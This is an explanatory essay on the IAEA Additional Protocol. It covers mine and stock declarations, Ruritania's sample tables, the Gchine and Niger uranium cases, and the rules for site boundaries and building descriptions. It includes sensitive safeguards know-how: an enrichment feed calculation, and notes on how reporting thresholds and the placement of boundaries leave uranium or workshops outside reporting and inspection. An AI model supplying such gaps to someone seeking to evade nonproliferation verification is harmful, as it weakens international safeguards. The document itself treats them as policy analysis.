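Each 10-tonne threshold is 20 tonnes for thorium. The state also adds up its smaller stores, counting only those that hold more than one tonne, and reports the sum if it exceeds the same threshold. It marks each stock as nuclear, non-nuclear or "not designated", which suits a strategic stockpile or material waiting for a buyer. Once the uranium is in its final non-nuclear form, such as a finished ceramic, the state does not have to declare it.

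These thresholds allow sizeable quantities to go unreported. A country whose only store is a warehouse with nine tonnes of uranium does not have to report it. It could also sell nine tonnes to each of ten countries for ceramics, and if the buyers imported no more than that, none of the eleven governments would have to report the trade.

Some governments know much more about their uranium than they have to tell the IAEA. The practice guide describes how a state can set up accounting areas with their own codes for its concentration plants, and record each transfer between mines, plants and refineries. Governments have a commercial reason to keep such records, because supply agreements often require them to track uranium by its country of origin.

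### What goes into the mine entry

For each mine or concentration plant, a state declares the element, type of operation, status, location and estimated annual capacity. A mine and a plant that work together can share an entry. Capacity is given in tonnes of uranium or thorium, whereas companies often count tonnes of oxide. The usual oxide, U3O8, is about 85 per cent uranium by weight, so a plant that can make 100 tonnes of it a year has a declared capacity of about 85 tonnes of uranium.

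The status can be operating, temporarily closed or permanently closed. The state must declare closed mines too, but it declares a permanently closed mine only once, with a capacity of zero. It can also volunteer the locations of former mines where the land has been restored.

A state declares its national production as separate totals for uranium and thorium. The Protocol sets no deadline for answering an IAEA request for the output of a single mine or plant. The guidelines suggest 60 days, based on the time the Protocol allows a state to confirm an import of listed equipment. Once the IAEA has asked about a mine, it would like the state to include that mine's output every year without another request.

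Uranium also comes from operations that few people would call uranium mines. Olympic Dam in Australia is mainly a copper mine, yet it is among the world's larger uranium producers. Phosphate rock often contains around 100 grams of uranium per tonne, so a fertiliser works that treats a million tonnes of rock a year may handle about 100 tonnes of uranium. If the works recovers some of that uranium, the state declares it as a by-product, but there is nothing to declare if it all leaves in the fertiliser. An idle workshop that could make rotor tubes is likewise not declared. The practice guide warns that the person who knows the quantities at a mine is often the logistics or export officer, not the radiation protection officer a nuclear regulator would be more likely to call.

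Thorium matters because it turns into uranium-233, another weapons-usable material, when it absorbs neutrons in a reactor. A state declares its thorium concentration plants but no thorium mines, probably because hardly anyone mines thorium for its own sake. It is usually mined with rare earths or titanium minerals, so a duty to declare thorium mines would apply to many companies that never separate thorium.

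### Ruritania's mines

The IAEA's sample declaration for Ruritania contains most of these cases.

| Entry | Operation | Status | Capacity (tonnes of uranium or thorium a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6-1 | Comstock, uranium mine and concentration | Operating | 300 |
| 6-2 | Comstock, second uranium mine and concentration | Permanently closed | 0 |
| 6-3 | J. Roger Milling, thorium concentration | Operating | 100 |
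| 6-4 | Eldorado, uranium mine | Temporarily closed | 40 |
| 6-5 | Eldorado, uranium concentration | Operating | 90 |
| 6-6 | Eldorado, second uranium mine | Operating | 90 |
| 6-7 | Rurifert, uranium from phosphate | Operating | 1 |

Ruritania also declares national production of 250 tonnes of uranium and 90 tonnes of thorium.

The three operations that make concentrate have a combined capacity of 300 + 90 + 1 = 391 tonnes, so Ruritania's production of 250 tonnes is about 64 per cent of what it could make. Adding up every uranium line gives 521 tonnes, which is too high because it counts Eldorado's uranium twice, once as ore leaving the mine and again as concentrate leaving the plant, and includes 40 tonnes from a closed mine. Dividing by 521 would give 48 per cent and wrongly suggest that more than half the industry was idle.

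Eldorado's concentration plant is operating, although it has the same coordinates as a closed mine. The working mine is about 30 kilometres away, so the company must be bringing in ore from there. Reopening the closed mine would do little to raise output quickly, because Eldorado could then dig enough ore for 130 tonnes of uranium a year but could still concentrate only 90.

The national total does not show how much each company produced. Eldorado and Rurifert might have worked at full capacity, leaving 159 tonnes for Comstock, or Comstock might have produced all 250 tonnes while the others produced nothing. Only a request for individual figures would settle this.

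The sample has some defects that a government should avoid copying. The IAEA gave the number 7 to both Rurifert and the national uranium total, so a reference to "6-7" could mean either. The first update lists the thorium plant's capacity as zero while the plant is closed for at least two years of maintenance and building work. The guidelines reserve zero for permanent closure, so the better model is the entry for Eldorado's temporarily closed mine, which keeps its capacity of 40 tonnes. The update also gives no new uranium total, so the reader has to assume that output has stayed at 250.

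Ruritania's thorium figures are also inconsistent. On 1 October 2001 the country declares a stock of 24 tonnes, all for nuclear fuel. Two weeks later it exports 25 tonnes for non-nuclear use, and at the end of December it still has 20 tonnes. The plant produces nothing in that period, and a 25-tonne import arrives only in December. The exported thorium could have come from many stores of a tonne or less, which a state does not have to count, but more probably the IAEA's staff never checked whether the numbers they invented balanced. A real government that submitted these tables should expect the IAEA to ask for an explanation.

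### How much uranium is enough

The significant quantity for highly enriched uranium is 25 kilograms of uranium-235. An enrichment plant divides its feed into a product with more uranium-235 and a leftover, called tails, with less. Since the plant neither creates nor destroys uranium, the amount of feed it needs is

feed = product × (product share − tails share) ÷ (feed share − tails share)

where each share is the fraction of uranium-235. At 93 per cent enrichment, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 is contained in 26.9 kilograms of uranium. Natural uranium is 0.711 per cent uranium-235, and an operator might leave 0.3 per cent in the tails. The formula then gives 26.9 × (0.93 − 0.003) ÷ (0.00711 − 0.003), or about 6,060 kilograms. With tails of 0.2 per cent, the operator would need only about 4.9 tonnes but would have to do more enrichment work to get the same product.

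Six tonnes is 2.4 per cent of Ruritania's declared output. If an official rounded the total to the nearest ten tonnes, the rounding alone could hide up to five tonnes. The unused capacity of 141 tonnes would be enough for about 23 significant quantities. The threshold for reporting a stock is 10 tonnes, well above six, so a state can hold enough natural uranium for one weapon without having to report it.

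The stock declarations do little to narrow this. Ruritania reports 1,634 tonnes of impure uranium on 1 October 2001 and 1,629 tonnes at the end of December. At its declared rate, it would have produced about 62 tonnes in those three months. It also imported 12 tonnes and exported 28 for non-nuclear use, so the stock should have grown by about 46 tonnes, but it fell by five. The missing 51 tonnes may have gone to the conversion plant, into finished ceramics or to foreign customers for reactor fuel, all of which are lawful. An analyst would need other reports to find out, and would still be looking for six tonnes within a difference of 51.

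However, a few secret tonnes of yellowcake are useless without plants to convert and enrich them or a reactor to irradiate them, and those plants are harder to hide. The mine declaration is better suited to revealing large discrepancies, such as a country producing hundreds of tonnes a year with no reactor programme, exports or growing stockpile to account for them.

### Gchine

Gchine is a small uranium mine near Bandar Abbas in southern Iran. Iran signed an Additional Protocol in December 2003 and applied it voluntarily until early 2006. Arms Control Wonk's blog post *Gchine (Gehine)* (2005) quotes what Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's Director General, reported about the mine in 2004. The ore was near the surface and of low and variable grade, so Iran would dig it from an open pit and process it in a mill on the same site. The design capacity was 21 tonnes of uranium a year. Iran said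 mining had begun by July 2004 and it had already tested the mill.

At full capacity, Gchine could supply the feed for about three and a half significant quantities a year, but only around a tenth of what a large power reactor needs. Iran Watch (2011), a database of organisations linked to Iranian weapons programmes, puts the reserves at 40 tons. If that is right, the mine would have run out in about two years. These figures make an energy purpose less convincing, but they don't prove a military one, since countries also open small mines to gain experience.

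The IAEA wanted to know who had run the project and how a newly founded company had built the mill so quickly. Iran supplied documents, and in February 2008 the IAEA said it no longer considered the question outstanding.

In 2018, Israeli agents removed nuclear documents from a warehouse in Tehran. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, concluded from them in *Anatomy of Iran's Deception and How Iran Benefited* that the Gchine mine had belonged to AMAD, Iran's secret military programme to develop nuclear weapons. By this account, Iran moved the mine to its atomic energy organisation to make it look civilian as inspections spread, and considered several contractors before naming Kimia Maadan as the official one. The group links the timing to Iran's declarations under the Protocol. The account is open to dispute, because Iran has dismissed the archive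 as a fabrication and outside researchers have seen only what Israel showed them. If it is correct, the documents that satisfied the IAEA in 2008 were part of a cover story.

The version of the study published by FDD (2018), a think tank critical of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, points out that the Protocol did not require a full history of Iran's mines and mills. A state declares each site's current operator, location, status and capacity. Iran could have declared Gchine correctly without mentioning that the army had controlled the mine a year or two earlier, or how much uranium it had already produced. The same gap exists for any mine that was working before its country's protocol came into force.

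When Iran stopped applying the Protocol, its duty to declare mines lapsed, and the IAEA had to negotiate for the information. Azernews, an Azerbaijani newspaper, reported that Iran agreed to give the IAEA information about the Gchine mine and managed access to it. The agreement also covered Saghand, an underground mine in central Iran with an estimated output of 50 tonnes a year. The 2015 deal later brought closer monitoring of Iranian concentrate.

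### Large producers and Niger's unsold uranium

Six tonnes would be more than a quarter of a year's output at Gchine, but Kazakhstan produces that much in less than three hours. Kazakhstan has had a protocol in force since 2007 and mines more than 20,000 tonnes of uranium a year, about two-fifths of the world's supply. No annual estimate of its national production could be accurate enough to show whether six tonnes were missing.

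Niger, whose protocol has also been in force since 2007, produces far less, but its stock of concentrate is the subject of an international dispute. According to World Nuclear News' *Niger awards Arlit uranium mining permit to state-owned company* (2026), the French company Orano owned 63.4 per cent of SOMAÏR, the operator of the Arlit mine, and the state owned the rest. Niger revoked Orano's mining permits after a military coup in July 2023 and nationalised SOMAÏR in June 2025. In September 2025 an arbitration tribunal attached to the World Bank ordered Niger not to sell or transfer the uranium SOMAÏR had produced. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Uranium du Niger* (2026) reported in May that more than 1,800 tonnes of concentrate, worth about $380 million, still had no buyer.

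In November 2025 a convoy carrying about 1,000 tonnes of uranium left Arlit, and the load ended up at the airport in Niamey, Niger's capital. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Uranium : le Niger accélère les échanges avec la Russie* (2026) reported that by October 2026 Niger was offering the uranium for sale and talking to two Russian state companies, Uranium One and TENEX.

Niger and Orano disagree about who owns the uranium, but for the Protocol only its quantity and location matter. If the 1,000 tonnes are oxide, they contain about 850 tonnes of uranium, enough for some 140 significant quantities. The load was apparently at the airport on 31 December 2025, so Niger's update due in May 2026 should have listed the airport as a location with more than 10 tonnes and marked the stock as "not designated". Outsiders cannot check this, because the IAEA keeps declarations confidential. In August 2026 the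 government awarded the Arlit permit to TSUMCO, a new state company, so the mine entry in the update for 2026 should name a different operator.

Camer.be's *Niger* (2026), a September news article, reports that Niger promised to sell its uranium openly and in keeping with its non-proliferation obligations. Those obligations would require little if the buyer were Russia, a nuclear-weapon state. Paragraph 34(a) covers exports to non-nuclear-weapon states, and the Protocol's export rule covers only exports for non-nuclear uses. So Niger could sell all 850 tonnes to Russia for reactor fuel without having to report it, unless the uranium was to go on to a non-nuclear-weapon state. The IAEA would see that the stock was missing from Niger's next annual update, but would have to rely on voluntary reports or its own questions to learn where it had gone.

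### Testing a declared figure from outside

Sahel Intelligence's *Niger : Cargaison d'uranium bloquée à l'aéroport de Niamey* describes satellite images, analysed by AFP, of 34 trucks arriving at the airport between 3 and 5 December 2025. Only four were still visible by 14 January. AFP could not formally establish what the trucks were carrying, but a group of West African journalists was among those who identified the cargo as uranium. A shipment of 1,000 tonnes would average about 29 tonnes per truck, which is reasonable for a heavy lorry. The images are consistent with a uranium shipment, but equally consistent with other cargo.

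At an open-pit mine, an analyst can make a somewhat better estimate by measuring how much the pit has grown. To convert the volume of rock into tonnes of uranium, the analyst also needs to know how much of the rock was ore, what share of the ore was uranium (the grade), and how much of that uranium the mill recovered. At a grade of 0.1 per cent and a recovery of 90 per cent, producing 250 tonnes of uranium would take about 280,000 tonnes of ore. Satellites can show that a mine is moving roughly this much material, but they cannot measure the grade.

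An analyst who knows the ore tonnage and the grade to within 10 per cent each, which is a generous assumption, can estimate output to within about 14 per cent if the two errors are independent. That margin is 35 tonnes, or nearly six significant quantities, for a mine that produces 250 tonnes a year, and about three tonnes, or half a significant quantity, for one the size of Gchine. Imagery is therefore a more sensitive test of a small mine than of a large one, although "low but variable" ore like Gchine's would make the error bigger. It is much less useful for an underground mine like Saghand, and it works poorly for most of Kazakhstan's production, where companies pump acid through the ore and bring the uranium up in solution, leaving no pit to measure.

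Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, similarly told the Security Council in October 2026 that remote monitoring had found no sign of rebuilding at Iran's bombed nuclear sites, but that "nothing replaces access to the facilities" (Arab News, *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites*).

Published production statistics can also be compared with a declaration, but they usually come from the same companies and ministries that supply it, so the same false figure could appear in both. Differences may arise only because one source gives tonnes of oxide and the other tonnes of uranium, or because one uses a financial year. Press figures can be less reliable still. When Niger offered in February 2026 to return Orano's share of a stockpile, Miningmx's *Niger to return French uranium stockpile* put the share at 95,000 tons out of 150,000, although world mines produce about 60,000 tonnes a year.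 La Nouvelle Tribune gave about 95 tonnes, so Miningmx's figure was probably a thousand times too high.

Foreign buyers are a better source because they have less reason to protect the producer's figure. The IAEA compares the exports one state reports with the imports others report, and asks about shipments that do not match. This can reveal a false export figure, but it does not check the uranium that a country keeps at home.

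The IAEA has to send inspectors to check that uranium. At a declared mine or concentration plant, the Protocol lets them count containers, take measurements and samples, and examine records of the material's quantity, origin and destination. At a factory outside a nuclear site, they may examine production and shipping records but have no explicit right to count or measure nuclear material. Because the Protocol forbids systematic checking, the IAEA cannot audit every mine each year and has to choose which to visit. Inspectors have a realistic chance of noticing a small loss if the operator keeps honest records. Six tonnes of uranium, as oxide, fills about eighteen ordinary steel drums.

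## Drawing a site boundary and describing each building

Eighteen drums of uranium take up little room, but turning them into weapons material requires skilled staff, ventilation, waste treatment, guards, a strong electricity supply and often hot cells. A nuclear research centre already has most of these. A government could hide a small project there among dozens of ordinary buildings, as Iraq did at Tuwaitha, so the state must describe every building on the site, even the canteen. However, the state itself decides where the site ends, which weakens this requirement.

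### What counts as a site

Under Article 18.b of the IAEA's model text, a site is the area that the state marks out around a nuclear facility or a location outside facilities (LOF) in the information it gives the IAEA about that place. Facilities include reactors, separate stores of nuclear material, and plants for conversion, enrichment, fuel fabrication or reprocessing. Any other place that customarily uses nuclear material is a facility if it uses more than one effective kilogram, and a LOF if it uses that much or less. This unit gives more weight to material closer to weapons use. One effective kilogram is a kilogram of plutonium, 10 tonnes of natural uranium or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium (what remains after enrichment has removed much of the uranium-235).

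According to the IAEA's practice guide, a laboratory that converts uranium or makes fuel is a facility, not a LOF, even if it works at bench scale with a few grams.

The state draws the site boundary, but Article 18.b requires the site to include all installations "co-located" with the facility or LOF "for the provision or use of essential services". These include hot cells for irradiated materials that contain no nuclear material, installations for treating or storing waste, and buildings associated with the manufacturing listed in Annex I. A state therefore cannot exclude a rotor-tube workshop next to an enrichment plant from the plant's site.

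After a facility shuts down, the state must keep declaring its site under the Protocol until the IAEA confirms that the facility has been decommissioned. By then, the operator must have removed or disabled the equipment essential to the facility's use. Finland's FiR 1 research reactor ran for the last time on 30 June 2015, according to World Nuclear News' *Decommissioning of Finnish research reactor completed*. Its irradiated fuel went to the United States in February 2021, and the operator, the research organisation VTT, dismantled the reactor between 2023 and 2025. Finland therefore had to keep declaring the site for roughly ten years after the last run. A closed LOF keeps its site only if it had hot cells or did work related to conversion, enrichment, fuel fabrication or reprocessing.

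### Which buildings belong on it

Whether a building is part of a site depends on where it is and what it does for the nuclear work there. The IAEA's guidelines interpret "essential services" as services essential to the site's nuclear activities. A training centre or computing centre just outside the fence is part of the site if the nuclear work depends on it. Electrical substations and sewage works are included if they are beside the reactor, but a state may leave them out if they are elsewhere. Mechanical workshops, cooling towers, general stores and shielded cask stores are also included when they are co-located, as are buildings that house declared nuclear research.

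The guidelines set no distance for "near" or "co-located", so a state could reasonably include or exclude a workshop 300 metres from the fence. Because Article 18.b includes the words "or use", a building that uses the nuclear facility's services, such as a laboratory that sends it radioactive waste for treatment, may belong on the site even if it provides none in return.

Ownership does not affect whether a building falls within the site boundary, because otherwise a government could exclude a building by selling it to a friendly company. The practice guide also advises states to follow the actual physical limits of the working site and not to put up fences to keep inspectors away from part of it.

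### Writing the entry and drawing the map

A state makes a separate declaration for each site and a separate entry for each building. It identifies each building by a number or name that also appears on the site map. The practice guide recommends the name the staff already use, because an invented one is likely to cause confusion when the site sends in changes. If the building is part of a facility or LOF, the state adds the code of that facility or LOF.

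The description of each building covers its number of floors, approximate floor area (or dimensions), use and, where the use does not make them obvious, main contents. A cafeteria's contents need no description, but a warehouse's do, because it might hold office furniture or spare centrifuge parts. A state need not repeat what it has already told the IAEA in a facility's design information if that information is still accurate.

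States do not have to describe a building's past use. But inspectors may take environmental samples in any building on a site, and traces of uranium can remain long after the work has stopped. For this reason, the IAEA's 2016 guidance suggests that states mention earlier use of nuclear material. It is much easier for a state to mention a laboratory that closed in the 1970s in its declaration than to explain a positive sample later.

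The practice guide uses "building" broadly, to include pump houses, storage yards, underground structures and anything else inside the boundary that is visible in a satellite image. A tent or temporary shed counts if it will stay up for a substantial period, such as a year. Officials can leave it out if it was standing on 31 December but is gone by the time they prepare the declaration.

The map shows the exact boundary, all buildings and other structures, and features such as roads, railways and rivers. It needs a scale and an arrow or other mark showing north. The IAEA also asks for the coordinates of at least one point, so that its analysts can line the map up with satellite images. The agency prefers files made for geographic information systems, although a state may attach an ordinary image. If some buildings are far from the main facility, the practice guide recommends a second map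 that shows them at a legible size.

The practice guide suggests appointing a site representative to collect this information from the organisations on the site, and finding a contact for each building. If a building's owner is rarely there, someone else should have the key. The state can also use a building's entry in the declaration to warn of practical obstacles, such as a store whose ventilation must run for 24 hours before anyone can safely go in.

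A list of every building, its use and its location would also help a thief or saboteur, so states usually encrypt their site declarations. The Protocol does not require a government to publish how many sites or buildings it has declared.

### Ruritania's research centre

The IAEA's fictional state declares two sites, a research centre with 26 entries (22 buildings and four security gates) and a power reactor with 13. Most of the entries are routine, which is normal for a site declaration. A selection from the research centre shows how the important entries are mixed in with the rest.

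| Entry | Building | Declared floor area (square metres) | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-1 | RBE | Not given | Pilot centrifuge enrichment plant |
| 3-3 | RBR | Not given | Reactor for research and isotope production |
| 3-4 | RA-1 | 850 | Hot cells for examining irradiated fuel and other materials |
| 3-8 | RA-5 | 500 | Radiochemistry |
| 3-15 | RA-12 | 1,100 | Cafeteria and store |
| 3-19 | RA-16 | 3,000 | Isotope production, with hot cells |
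| 3-21 | RA-18 | 1,070 | Enrichment development and centrifuge manufacturing |
| 3-22 | RA-19 | 460 | Mechanical and optical workshops |

Ruritania refers to design information from 1998 for the enrichment plant and from 1982 for the reactor. This is allowed, but the reactor information was 19 years old when Ruritania sent the declaration, and a careful official would check that nobody had altered the building since 1982.

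Ruritania declares a total floor area of 850 square metres for RA-1, but the 500-square-metre main floor and 250-square-metre partial basement add up to only 750. The discrepancy is probably a typing error by the IAEA's staff. In a real declaration, the IAEA would want an explanation, because RA-1 is a hot-cell building and 100 square metres is enough for several more cells.

Rotating Machines Inc. makes its centrifuges in building RA-18. Ruritania also declares that the Advanced Projects Agency, a government laboratory, leases about a third of the space. According to Ruritania's research declaration, the agency uses it to study whether a laser method for separating other isotopes would work for uranium. A reader has to follow the cross-references to see that two different enrichment technologies share this single-storey building.

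Those references are also necessary because entries for the same building can give different addresses. Ruritania gives the manufacturer's address as Cook Street in Palo Bajo and the agency's as Main Avenue in Pointsmore, although both entries concern RA-18. At least one must be an office address, although the IAEA advises giving the place where the work happens. Only the building number shows that the two organisations share a building.

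In the first update, the agency's share of RA-18 rises from a third to half, or from about 357 to 535 square metres. Ruritania explains only that the agency's work has expanded. However, its research update of the same date reports no expansion of the laser study in RA-18. The update instead reports an extension of a different phase of the project, an engineering and cost study that the agency carries out at its headquarters. The agency may have needed room for two large lasers, or it may have started something else. The IAEA could ask under Article 2.c, which entitles it to a clarification of anything a state has declared.

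Ruritania also does not explain who gave up the space. If Rotating Machines did, the firm's capacity may have fallen, but the manufacturing update does not mention a decrease.

Ruritania also made a smaller mistake when it rewrote the same entry. It left out the first version's note that managed access might apply in parts of RA-18. Ruritania can still ask for managed access when inspectors arrive, and the note remains in the factory's own entry, but the inspectors may reasonably wonder whether the restriction has been dropped.

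### What an unchanged entry means

Ruritania's update for the research centre contains only the entry for RA-18, so the other 25 entries remain in effect. For the power reactor, Ruritania writes "No change" at the top. Leaving out unchanged entries causes less trouble here than it does for a factory's output, because most buildings have the same floor area and purpose from one year to the next. But the IAEA cannot tell whether an official visited a building and found it unchanged or nobody has looked at it since the first declaration. A demolished building also stays in the declaration until someone remembers to report the demolition.

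Some governments check what operators declare. In one example in the practice guide, a safeguards authority begins work on its updates every February and sends staff to every facility to confirm them. Finland's regulator also runs its own inspections. *Implementing nuclear non-proliferation in Finland* (Hämäläinen and Karhu, 2008) reports that the materials and activities inspectors examined in 2007 matched the licence holders' declarations, and that there was no sign of undeclared nuclear work.

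### Three buildings outside the line

Ruritania's research centre used to include three more buildings, B-1, B-2 and B-3, which were inside the boundary Ruritania gave the IAEA in earlier design information. Researchers there studied how to mine, mill and refine ore with less than 50 parts per million of uranium. The work stopped when it became clear that recovering the uranium would cost more than buying it, and Ruritania sold the buildings to private companies. One does solid-state physics in B-1, and another does bio-engineering in B-2 and B-3.

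In its new declaration, Ruritania draws the boundary so that all three fall outside. It marks the old boundary on the map with a dotted line and attaches an explanation of the buildings' history and new uses. It adds that the owners are willing to meet the IAEA, although both companies regard their work as highly proprietary.

The IAEA offers this as a model of how to explain an exclusion. It is a good example of openness, but an incomplete argument for the new boundary. Ownership is irrelevant, so the sale does not by itself take the buildings off the site. The boundary depends on whether they still provide or use services essential to the nuclear work, which Ruritania does not address. Leaving out the bio-engineering company is reasonable if it has its own power, waste disposal and staff, but much harder to justify if its building still sends radioactive waste to the centre's treatment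 plant.

If Ruritania had moved the line without comment, the IAEA would probably have noticed. It had the old boundary on file, and the guidelines recommend an explanation whenever a new boundary differs from the previous one or has an odd shape that seems to avoid a building. Satellite images would also show three buildings just outside the line. A boundary that was wrong from the start is harder to catch, because the IAEA has no earlier version to compare it with. The practice guide acknowledges the difficulty. When a building is missing from the declaration, the IAEA may have to judge its connection to the site from its distance, appearance and history.

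### Universities, split sites and hospitals

A power station usually has one fence, one operator and one purpose, but a university may have one laboratory with nuclear material and fifty buildings without any. Similarly, at many former nuclear research centres, companies that do other work now rent most of the space.

In such cases, the IAEA's guidelines advise a state to declare the buildings relevant to the nuclear activities and to describe others nearby in an attachment. The attachment should cover any building that once held nuclear material or housed nuclear work, even though it is no longer part of the site. One authority in the practice guide at first declared its whole campus instead and listed the unrelated buildings separately, including offices, garages and basic research laboratories.

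The wide boundary gives the IAEA little reason to suspect that the state is hiding something, but inspectors can ask to enter any building inside it, so every tenant has to be ready for them. Inspectors would leave most tenants alone under the narrow boundary, but the state can expect more questions about what lies outside it. For a research centre with a secretive past, the wide boundary seems better, since the IAEA would ask questions anyway.

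Tenants also move, so the practice guide suggests collecting new information whenever someone signs a lease. Alternatively, the state can describe a building as "leased office space" or "leased warehouse space" and name the property manager as the permanent contact. The second method saves work, but a warehouse's use can then change every year without the declaration changing. It also works only if the manager can let inspectors in.

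A site can consist of two or more separate areas, for example when a centre has sold the land between them or when an installation that provides an essential service is some distance from the reactor. The state can declare the areas as one site, and the IAEA recommends that it explain why they are separate.

A hospital may be a LOF if it has a cancer-treatment machine that uses depleted uranium, which is very dense, to shield its powerful radiation source. If it is, its government has to declare a site there, which can be as small as the treatment room. Several hospitals may share a single account for their nuclear material, but each one still needs its own site declaration. A country with no nuclear industry could therefore have thirty site declarations if thirty of its hospitals had these machines.

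To avoid this, the IAEA advises states to request that the uranium be exempted from safeguards on the basis of its non-nuclear use. A place that holds only exempted material is not a LOF and has no site. This applies only if the hospital has no other nuclear material still under safeguards. The national authority must also keep track of the exempted uranium in case somebody moves or scraps the machine.

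Whether a state must report exempted material depends on why the IAEA exempted it. If the reason was the small quantity, the state must still report the material every year under another article of the Protocol. If the reason was its use, the state reports the material only when it has not yet reached its final form and exceeds a threshold, which is 20 tonnes for depleted uranium. Shielding already built into a machine has reached its final form, so a hospital with an exemption based on use should no longer appear in the declarations.

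### Asking about places beyond the boundary

Article 2.b.(ii) is the IAEA's main remedy for a site boundary that may be too tight. The IAEA can name a location outside a site that it thinks "might be functionally related" to the site's activities, and ask who works at that location and what they do. The state must make "every reasonable effort" to answer, but it doesn't have to volunteer the information. The Protocol sets no fixed deadline. The IAEA proposes a time for consultations and indicates how urgent the matter is.

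Ruritania receives such a request dated 25 March 2002 and replies on 28 April.

| Location | What Ruritania describes | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 km south of the research centre | A building of about 600 square metres where a firm makes precision, computer-controlled machine tools | ARGO Precision Machining, private |
| 2.4 km south of the research centre | Two warehouses of about 800 square metres each, on a railway siding, for heavy-duty transport casks | Ruritania Railways, state-owned |
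| 7.8 km south of the power reactor | Two buildings, 1,200 square metres in total, where a firm makes corrosion-resistant steel vessels for the chemical industry | Prestige Metal Fabricators, private |

The IAEA might have asked about these businesses because precision machine tools can make centrifuge parts, heavy rail casks can carry spent fuel, and a plant that dissolves spent fuel in acid needs corrosion-resistant vessels. Each business also has an obvious innocent explanation.

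Ruritania's answers meet the requirement, but they do not show whether any of the three is functionally related to a site. To determine that, the IAEA would need to know whether ARGO supplies Rotating Machines, whether Prestige has ever made a vessel for nuclear use, and whose fuel the casks carry. Article 2.b.(ii) entitles the IAEA only to a general description and the name of whoever does the work. It can then ask for clarification or, if a question remains, for access. Ruritania warns that a visit to ARGO would require covering some of the equipment.

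Answering the IAEA's question does not itself change the site boundary. If the railway warehouses turn out to store casks for the research centre, Ruritania can add them to the site in its next update. The IAEA can press for the change, but the state decides where the boundary goes.

### Why a factory's position matters

For a factory away from any nuclear site, the state has to declare only the address and scale of operations. It does not have to give the floor area, list the buildings or submit a site map. An isolated factory cannot provide a secret project with the staff and services of a nuclear centre, so the IAEA mainly needs to know whether the factory's output fits the country's declared programme and exports.

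If Rotating Machines moved from RA-18 to an industrial estate, Ruritania would still declare its centrifuges but could stop describing its building. The table shows how the IAEA's rights to visit would also change. Its last column covers a place that does not appear in the declarations.

| | RA-18, on the site | The same factory on an industrial estate | An undeclared place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason the IAEA needs for a visit | To assure itself that nothing undeclared is there | To resolve a question or inconsistency | To resolve a question or inconsistency |
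| Usual notice | 24 hours, or two if inspectors are already working on the site | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| If the state cannot provide access | The Protocol offers no substitute | The state must try to satisfy the IAEA by other means | The state must try to satisfy the IAEA at adjacent locations or by other means |
| What inspectors may do | Look around, take environmental samples, measure radiation, apply seals | Look around, take environmental samples, measure radiation, examine relevant production and shipping records | Take environmental samples, then look around and measure radiation if the samples leave the matter unresolved |

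A place that a state describes in reply to a request under Article 2.b.(ii) moves from the last column to the middle one. Even an unhelpful reply about ARGO would therefore let inspectors with an unresolved question ask to look around and examine the firm's records without taking samples first.

On most of these points, the IAEA is better placed when the factory is on the site. The exception is production records, which Article 6 of the model text lists among the things inspectors may examine at a factory elsewhere but not at a place on a site. Inspectors could therefore reach RA-18 at two hours' notice and count the centrifuges on the floor, but the Protocol gives them no explicit right to check the records to confirm that Rotating Machines had made only 20. They could ask to see the records, and Ruritania would find it hard to justify refusing. The drafters may have assumed that ordinary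 inspections would cover whatever mattered on a site, but those inspections concern nuclear material, which an empty rotor tube does not contain.

Under Article 18.b, a government cannot leave a workshop beside its enrichment plant out of the site boundary. A government that wanted to keep inspectors away from a workshop could instead build it on an industrial estate ten kilometres away, which the Protocol does not prohibit.

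## Checking the declarations against one another and against other evidence

The IAEA cannot search a whole country for a workshop that the government has left out of its declarations. Its staff can only compare the declarations with one another and with everything else they know about the state, then ask about whatever doesn't fit.

### Each declaration alone, then all of them together

A state evaluation group, made up of IAEA staff with the relevant expertise, does this work for each state. Goodman and Stern, in *Updating the Annexes to the IAEA Additional Protocol*, explain that the agency first reviews each kind of information separately and then combines them in a consistency analysis, allowing for how reliable and detailed each source is. (Goodman was writing from the US State Department and Stern from Brookhaven National Laboratory.)

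Some problems appear at the first stage because an entry is internally inconsistent. For instance, the areas of the two floors of Ruritania's hot-cell building add up to 100 square metres less than the total the country declares. Analysts can also compare an entry with the previous year's version.

Inspectors can ask harder questions when they read the declarations together. Rotating Machines Inc. declares that it made 20 centrifuges for Ruritania's pilot enrichment plant, so those machines should be in the plant, in storage, on a scrap heap or abroad. Inspectors already visit the plant to check its uranium. If they see only eight new machines there, and Ruritania has reported no exports, Ruritania has to account for the other 12. Inspectors can often draw up a rough balance of centrifuges, although there is no formal one as there is for uranium.

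The group then turns to evidence that the state did not supply, or supplied for some other purpose.

| Evidence | What it might call into question | How it might mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Another state's export report | A low declared output, or a missing factory | The goods may be in storage or may have moved on |
| Customs statistics | A missing export report | One category can cover both centrifuge tubing and bicycle tubing |
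| Satellite images | A missing building, or one of the wrong size | A roof hides what is under it |
| Environmental samples | The declared use of a building | Traces may be decades old |
| Company websites and scientific papers | A declaration of "Nothing to Declare" | Firms exaggerate, and papers may describe abandoned work |

Goodman and Stern report that matching one state's exports with another's imports has helped the IAEA find anomalies and start investigations. The agency can also learn something about countries without a protocol, because a supplier country that has one must report what it ships to them. Analysts also use trade and procurement records to work out when an activity started or stopped. Goodman and Stern report that in some cases these timelines contradicted what the IAEA had been told, but they do not identify the cases.

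The IAEA has a fair amount of its own evidence, but not enough to watch everywhere. According to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), the agency acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images in 2025, collected nearly 1,000 samples and carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field. The images average about 15 per state for the year across the 191 states that Xinhua mentions. The IAEA has no reason to divide them evenly, so it needs a way to decide where to look.

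### Mapping the routes to a weapon

The IAEA relies partly on acquisition path analysis. The state evaluation group works out the routes by which a state could obtain enough weapons-usable material for one explosive, and estimates how long each would take. For example, a state might divert uranium from a declared store and enrich it in a secret plant, or misuse a declared reactor to make plutonium and then separate it in secret. The analysis does not require evidence that the state wants a weapon.

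The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes a revised procedure that the agency completed in 2024. Experts from 13 countries and the European Commission helped define a model undeclared facility, with standard times for processing one significant quantity. They also specified the industry, equipment and knowledge a state would need to build and run such a plant. The IAEA wanted different groups to reach the same answer about similar states, which is hard if each group makes its own assumptions about the facility.

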